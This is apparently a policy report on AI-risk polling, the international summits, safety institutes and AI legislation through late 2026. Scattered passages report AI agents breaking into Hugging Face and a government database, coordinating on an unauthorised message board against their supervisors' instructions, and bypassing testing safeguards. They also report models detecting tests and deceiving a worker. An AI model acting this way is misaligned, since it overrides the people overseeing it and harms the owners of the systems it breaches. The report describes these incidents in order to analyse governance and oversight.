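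People's actions also show how much an issue matters to them. In a Public First poll, 17 per cent said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, but even the highest count of signatures on the Superintelligence Statement equals only about one for every 2,000 American adults, and not every signatory is American. Most people have probably never seen the petition, so the comparison exaggerates their indifference. Still, signing takes a minute, and a politician looking for votes would notice how few worried people have organised.

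### Stop, slow down or continue

Most Americans want AI companies to be more cautious, but the share who want them to stop depends on the options a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30 per cent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent said they should slow down. When Public First offered two positions, 48 per cent agreed that AI is "good enough" and that companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted them to continue because more advanced AI could bring large benefits.

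The Quinnipiac poll let people choose slower progress, while the Politico poll asked them to choose between a pause and carrying on, and about a fifth chose neither. This probably explains why a halt is less popular in the Quinnipiac poll than in the Politico poll, even though 77 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop or slow down. The CBS poll of September 2026 also found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it. Dario Amodei's call for slower progress is therefore closer to the typical American's view than either the Superintelligence Statement or Trump's position is.

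The arguments included in a poll question seem to affect people's answers less than the response options do. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. The first asked only whether they supported one, and 57 per cent did. The second mentioned the technology leaders who had signed the pause letter and their fears, and support was 61 per cent. The third added the critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, and support was 60 per cent. With only about 330 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

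Yet YouGov had used the second version a few days earlier and found 69 per cent in favour. In that poll it asked about the pause first and extinction second, and in the later one it reversed the order. The earlier poll also came sooner after the letter and included adults who were not citizens. Any of these differences could explain the eight-point gap, so it is unwise to read much into small gaps between polls on a pause.

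Regulation is more popular than a pause, and less politically divisive. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. YouGov found in spring 2026 that 75 per cent wanted more regulation of AI and 4 per cent wanted less. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults and found that 65 per cent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the Politico poll, 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters wanted a pause. Legislators can therefore find support for safety rules among people who do not expect extinction.

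These questions let people support slower AI development without considering much that they would give up themselves. Slowing down sounds like a burden on AI companies, whose leaders most Americans do not trust. Support might be lower if a pollster mentioned that slowing down could delay a cure for cancer. Public First's option to continue did mention large benefits, though not lives saved, and respondents still favored a pause by 17 points.

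## What governments agreed to internationally

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments met at four international AI summits and issued a declaration at each, none of them legally binding. The signatories wrote about catastrophe and loss of control at the first two summits but dropped both subjects at the next two.

| Summit | Who signed | United States | China | Strongest words on catastrophe or control |
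|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | "severe risks" from models that "evade human oversight" |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | None |
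| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | None |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Rishi Sunak's government called the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In a speech a week earlier, Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He persuaded other governments to sign a more cautious text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories said the main dangers of frontier AI came from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

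In the Bletchley Declaration, five months after the Statement on AI Risk, governments including those of China and the United States acknowledged that developers might lose control of a system by accident. The declaration did not mention extinction. The governments promised only to study the risks together, write policies suited to their own circumstances and meet again in 2024.

At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" in a declaration published by the UK government (2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries described loss of control much more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model might get round its safeguards, deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without permission.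 They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised more than any government did. They included American, Chinese and Emirati firms, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below an intolerable level (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). Of everything agreed at the four summits, this comes closest to requiring a developer to stop. But the pledge was voluntary, and each company chose its own threshold for intolerable risk.

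### Paris and New Delhi

The French hosts called their meeting the AI Action Summit. In their statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and others published, the signatories said they aimed to advance the public interest and narrow the gap between countries with AI and countries without it. They announced a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. Their one short paragraph on safety praised the first two summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there" and promised to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity". Emmanuel Macron, the French president, used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France.

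The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement (ANI, 2025), but for different reasons. JD Vance had told the summit that he was there to talk about opportunity. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The signatures therefore don't show which governments took the danger seriously, since Britain refused partly over security and China could sign without acknowledging any risk of losing control of AI.

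India organised its summit around seven themes, which it called chakras, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) opens with a Sanskrit motto meaning "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and the signatories said that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many people hoped the meeting would help middle powers stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from keeping those benefits to themselves. A government with that worry has less reason to devote a summit to AI systems that its own companies are far from being able to build.

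The New Delhi text uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Its section on secure AI recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. Fortune described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The newsletter *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the change as a decisive shift away from "theoretical hazards".

The hosts' choices explain the change at least as well as the possibility that governments had looked into the danger and stopped believing in it. Each host set its own agenda, and a text that 90 countries will sign has to leave out whatever any of them strongly dislikes. Finland and Norway endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, but seven months later they led a call for mandatory testing of frontier models.

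### What the safety institutes can do

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own there, as Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) reported. Several other governments followed. The institutes' technical staff test frontier models, often before release, for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also study how to test for deception and how to keep a model under control. At Seoul, governments agreed that the institutes would share methods and work towards common testing guidelines.

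Neither the British nor the American institute began with legal power to demand a model or block its release. They depended on agreements with the companies, such as those the American institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Companies could decide what to hand over and how long to allow for testing, and could release a model whatever the testers found. They had some reason to cooperate, since government experts may know things about weapons that company staff do not, and a public refusal would look bad. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, enforces the AI Act.

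Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, a few days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also continued to study loss of control. The change therefore moved the British institute further from the harms that Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender wanted governments to deal with first, but left its work on the gravest dangers largely unchanged.

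The American institute changed more. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said that people had used regulation and censorship "under the guise of national security" for far too long. The centre was to serve as the industry's main contact in government, evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess rival countries' AI, and oppose what the administration considered burdensome regulation abroad. The department's examples of risks did not include loss of control, and people who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone could demonstrate that danger in time. But the centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies, and testing an AI's hacking ability is useful whether a person is using the AI or it is acting on its own.

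### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. About a hundred experts worked on it, advised by a panel that some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Bengio and his colleagues defined loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In 2025 they reported that experts broadly agreed existing systems were not capable of this, but disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it worth attention because the result could be so severe. Responses to the AI Impacts surveys varied similarly.

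The 2026 edition still judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but found them improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help. Models had also become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident does not meet the report's definition of loss of control, because people regained control, but the agents did several of the things the report had been tracking.

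The review gave ministers a common account of the evidence, which is harder to dismiss than an open letter. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

### The United Nations and the Red Lines call

The UN Security Council first debated AI in July 2023, when China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse" (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). In August 2025 the General Assembly created two permanent bodies, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise research without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties.

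A month later, on 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, former heads of state and several employees of AI companies. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI uses and capabilities, and to enforce the bans. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human approval.

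A list of forbidden acts is easier to negotiate than a ban on superintelligence, because governments don't have to agree on what superintelligence is. But such a list may miss the danger. Inspectors can check whether a system has copied itself, but if Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are right, the decisive step is building a sufficiently capable system, even one that has not yet done anything forbidden. As of December 2026, governments had not agreed on such a list.

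### The General Assembly in September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 national statements at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN panel had just published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, describing how the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

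UN Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He used "existential" more loosely than Nick Bostrom does. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that he used his last address to the General Assembly to propose a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by independent oversight. He said the danger was "technology without accountability".

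The most specific proposal came from the group led by Finland and Norway. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026), pointed to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The leaders asked for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission; others who counted 22 countries probably included the Commission. Neither the United States nor China, where companies build nearly all the leading models, backed the call.

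On 23 September France brought Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, before the Security Council. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Their requests overlapped but were not the same:

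- Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported. He also asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one.
- Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).
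- Amodei suggested beginning with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's models, and common standards for testing.

Only Bengio's licence would give a government the power to refuse. Altman's test is strict as written, but he did not say who would judge the evidence.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the company heads' warnings that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that such worries did not justify pausing development or constraining it with new global institutions. The day before, President Trump had told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme"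 for controlling AI. Russia's representative accepted that humans must keep control but said each state should decide how, according to a Chinese-language report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

### China's position

China has acknowledged the danger in official documents for longer than people who cite it as a reason to race might expect. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that listed possible future risks, including AI that acquires resources, copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. Apart from its mention of self-awareness, the passage closely resembles Bostrom's account of intermediate aims. The authorities released a third version of the framework on 14 September 2026, the day Trump called such fears a hoax.

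At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke mainly about fairness between states. He said countries should give equal weight to development and security, and should be free to choose their own AI technology. He warned against "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models, which Chinese companies release and other countries can run for themselves. This position suits China, which is subject to American export controls. But promoting open-source models conflicts with strict control of dangerous systems, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. China has said it favours global rules under the UN, which the American government opposes, but it may not accept a rule that held back its own companies.

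### Whether any state has accepted a limit

No state appears to have accepted a limit on developing superintelligence. The four summit declarations contain no such limit. On 24 September 2026, after that week's speeches, Aguirre was still asking every country to halt work on recursive self-improvement. His institute would have had good reason to announce it if any country had agreed.

Governments have accepted a few narrower restraints. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That restricts one use of AI but does not limit how capable AI may become. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature the first binding treaty on AI, which protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A country could comply with it while building a superintelligence. In 2026 the United States and China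 reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a "narrow" deal on AI incidents. Sharing news of accidents might build the trust needed to agree on a limit, though each country can do so while developing AI as fast as it likes.

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments issued another statement, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They began by affirming a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available, then described its development and adoption as "unprecedented drivers of economic, scientific, and social progress".

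## What national and state laws require

In October 2016 a committee of officials in Barack Obama's White House concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". They relied on what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. They argued that in the near term the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for some research on the longer term. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes their reasoning at length.

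That argument works for cheap measures that are useful anyway, such as research grants, but not for a licence or a ban, which costs a great deal and is worth having mainly if the fears are justified. In 2016 hardly anyone in Washington was asking for either, and even MIRI called the report "very promising". Obama told *Wired* that if general AI was three or five decades away, later generations would be "able to see it coming and figure it out". Most of the laws legislators have written since then would help officials see such a system coming, but very few would let them stop it.

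### Biden's order and its repeal

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in emergencies. The order required companies to tell the government when they were training a very large model and to share the results of their safety tests, but it gave nobody the power to block a model. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, more than any developer was known to have used at the time, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data.

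President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and Congress had passed nothing that could replace it. As of December 2025, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) showed only one AI bill that had become law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes.

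The administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves, as the think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, unless the developer can show otherwise. In the preamble, legislators listed loss of control among these risks, in almost the same words as the Bletchley Declaration. They also mentioned models that copy themselves or train other models.

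Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks these rules, and to order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Of the laws described here, this one gives officials the clearest power to stop a dangerous model. But that power applies to models on the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it in its own laboratory in California, where any recursive self-improvement would take place.

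California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to shut them down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

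A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also send summaries to the state describing the risks from models they use only internally. This partly addresses the risks inside laboratories that the European power does not cover, though officials receive only a summary and cannot order the company to act on it.

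New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended law does not include that ban. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers.

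Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit every year. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | What a large developer must do | Penalty | Can officials stop a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, on the EU market |
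| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, undergo an independent audit every year | Civil penalties | No |

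The state fines are small for these companies. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes, while the European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion. The state laws work mainly through publicity and the lawsuits that may follow if a company breaks a published promise. In September 2026, ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

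China's government can already block the release of an AI model. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessment mostly covers forbidden content, so a model could pass it and still threaten human survival in the way Bostrom describes.

### How Washington withdrew two models

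Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Trump administration officials spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and mainly tried to override state safety laws. Their attitude began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking.

In June Trump signed an order creating a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About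 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The federal government had therefore taken frontier models off the market for 19 days without any law on AI safety. A company that has seen this happen to a rival will take a Commerce Department request seriously, even under a voluntary framework. But nobody outside the government can tell what would lead officials to do it again. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials had acted that spring out of concern about hacking, and they might see no reason to act against a model whose main danger was that it hid its aims.

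At the end of September, two weeks after calling the fear of AI a hoax, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, promising to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, stop them from hacking into other systems, bring in outside auditors and have an independent committee of the board review the results. Trump called it "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no way to enforce the commitment.

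In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists religious organisations and consumers among the groups it will consult. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that Trump did not say what powers it would have. In December the force agreed the first deadlines with the six companies. By 31 December each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held its first board review. The companies' promises are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,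 notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

This is close to the first step Dario Amodei proposed in his September essay, which was to give outside evaluators lasting access. Much depends on what the auditors can see and whether they may publish it, and the companies have made no commitment on either point.

### The bills before Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have set national rules for frontier developers and, for three years, overridden state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation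 bill* (2026). Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law.

On 23 July the two representatives introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject. The bill provided for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers (summarized in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill did not advance further. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor of the House.

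Coxon's resignation prompted more activity in Congress but no votes. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, announced a bill requiring an AI "kill switch". Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their own safety bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators told Stanciuc that none of these bills was advancing (2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

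By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the June draft.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not put his name to this version.
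- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before a company used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people.

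SAFE is the only one of the three that deals directly with recursive self-improvement. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much computing power and other resources go into them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. They say the bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Even if the president signed SAFE in January 2027, most measures would not apply until July 2028, long after the date by which Amodei feared a major attack by AI agents.

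SAFE is still a discussion draft, and none of the three has passed. Any unpassed bill lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors must then reintroduce it. Democrats will then take control, which should make hearings and votes easier to get. But Trump opposes legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so supporters would need many Republicans besides Maloy.

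### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to ban superintelligence permanently. They announced their plan on 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon resigned, and cited the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents in that attack had acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. The full bill followed on 23 September.

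The bill's definition of superintelligence narrowed in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition would have banned AGI as well, and a prosecutor could have argued that it covered some models already on sale. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the text of the bill requires a system to beat people in most domains or tasks.

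Both versions also have an alternative test of whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This describes what people fear, but officials would find it very hard to apply. They could not safely let a system try, and a system capable of disempowering people might well be able to hide that ability.

The bill therefore also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, or modifying their own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes these systems as banned, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials. The difference is important because even GPT-4 deceived a Taskrabbit worker, so a strict ban on systems that can deceive people would cover most chatbots.

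A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier systems, oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite these controls. Developers would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before starting work on a model and get approval before releasing it.

Work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop at once, until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The European threshold is the same, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that amount, so the pause would affect every frontier developer. A president who disliked the law could shorten the pause by quickly appointing people willing to write lenient rules, while one who liked it could prolong the pause by taking years over the appointments.

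People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning they would lose the right to exist. These penalties would deter most executives, but they would matter less to someone who expected superintelligence to give its owner power over the government enforcing them.

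Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that the "most likely outcome" of the present course was an existential catastrophe. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the same danger, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. It will lapse in January with the other pending bills. The next Congress will be friendlier, but most Democrats have not supported a ban. For now the bill mainly makes proposals such as SAFE look moderate.

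### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

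Judges can order a company to stop an unfair practice under these laws, so the request has some legal basis. The warnings are also useful evidence, because a company can hardly argue that no reasonable person believes what its own chief executive has said. The plaintiffs still face serious obstacles. Private parties who sue under California's unfair competition law must show that they have already lost money or property, and extinction is a future harm. A judge may also think that legislators should make such a large decision.

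An earlier case over the Hugging Face attack fits existing law better because it concerns something that has already happened. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in this class action accuse OpenAI of breaking a computer fraud law and argue that its agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. If they win, developers will have a strong financial reason to contain their models, but the court would not decide whether OpenAI may build more capable ones.

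### Why governments have done so little

Trump says he opposes new laws because of the race with China. Casar said that people in the technology industry made a similar objection to his bill and would not accept a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. These statements are good evidence that the race is why the White House resists a slowdown. The race explains the lack of any safety law less well, because an audit or an incident report takes a company little time. The administration was also willing to withdraw two of America's best models in June when it thought security required it, even though this weakened the country's position in the race somewhat. Congress passed no frontier safety law under Biden either, although he favoured more oversight.

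The evidence for industry pressure is clearest in the states. Large companies opposed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed it, and the law he signed a year later included no power to block a model. New York's RAISE Act lost its prohibition on dangerous releases in much the same way. Investors including Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed a political fund, Leading the Future, which started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on the 2028 election to far exceed what AI interests spent on the 2026 midterms.

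Companies that ask for regulation also try to shape it. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. The company was asking for more regulation than Trump wanted and less than SAFE's sponsors did, so neither regulatory capture nor concern about safety alone explains its position well. Industry was not solely responsible for the failure of the Great American AI Act, which civil society groups and trade unions also opposed.

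Legislators also have little to lose by waiting, since few voters treat AI as a priority. Events in September 2026 support this explanation. Once AI danger was in the news every day, senators pressed for votes, Maryland's governor announced a plan to regulate AI, and likely presidential candidates hurried to publish proposals. But the attention led more readily to announcements than to laws. Voters' priorities alone also don't easily explain why California and New York acted a year earlier, since their voters were no more focused on extinction. Those states may have acted sooner because a single party controls both their governments, so supporters needed no votes from the other party.

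Disagreement among experts mattered most at the beginning. When the White House asked for advice in 2016, Stephen Smith, writing for the main American association of AI researchers, replied that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI came from misunderstanding what AI was. Officials who concluded that the matter could wait were following this advice. Ten years later researchers still give very different probabilities, but few would now tell a government that general AI is certainly decades away. The disagreement is now partly about the remedy. The Alliance for Secure AI, for example, has refused to endorse a ban. This disagreement leaves politicians without an obvious proposal to support. House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" in September and said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete"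 the principles in an earlier report by a House task force on AI.

Legislators have to define which systems their law covers. Biden set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, the EU at 10²⁵, and MIRI's proposed treaty at 10²⁴. Any such threshold goes out of date as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵ after about 27 months (8 × log₂ 10), and a law with the higher threshold would no longer cover it. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 was similar. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supported the original FRONTIER Act, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is "hard to measure" and moves too fast for any law to keep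 up.

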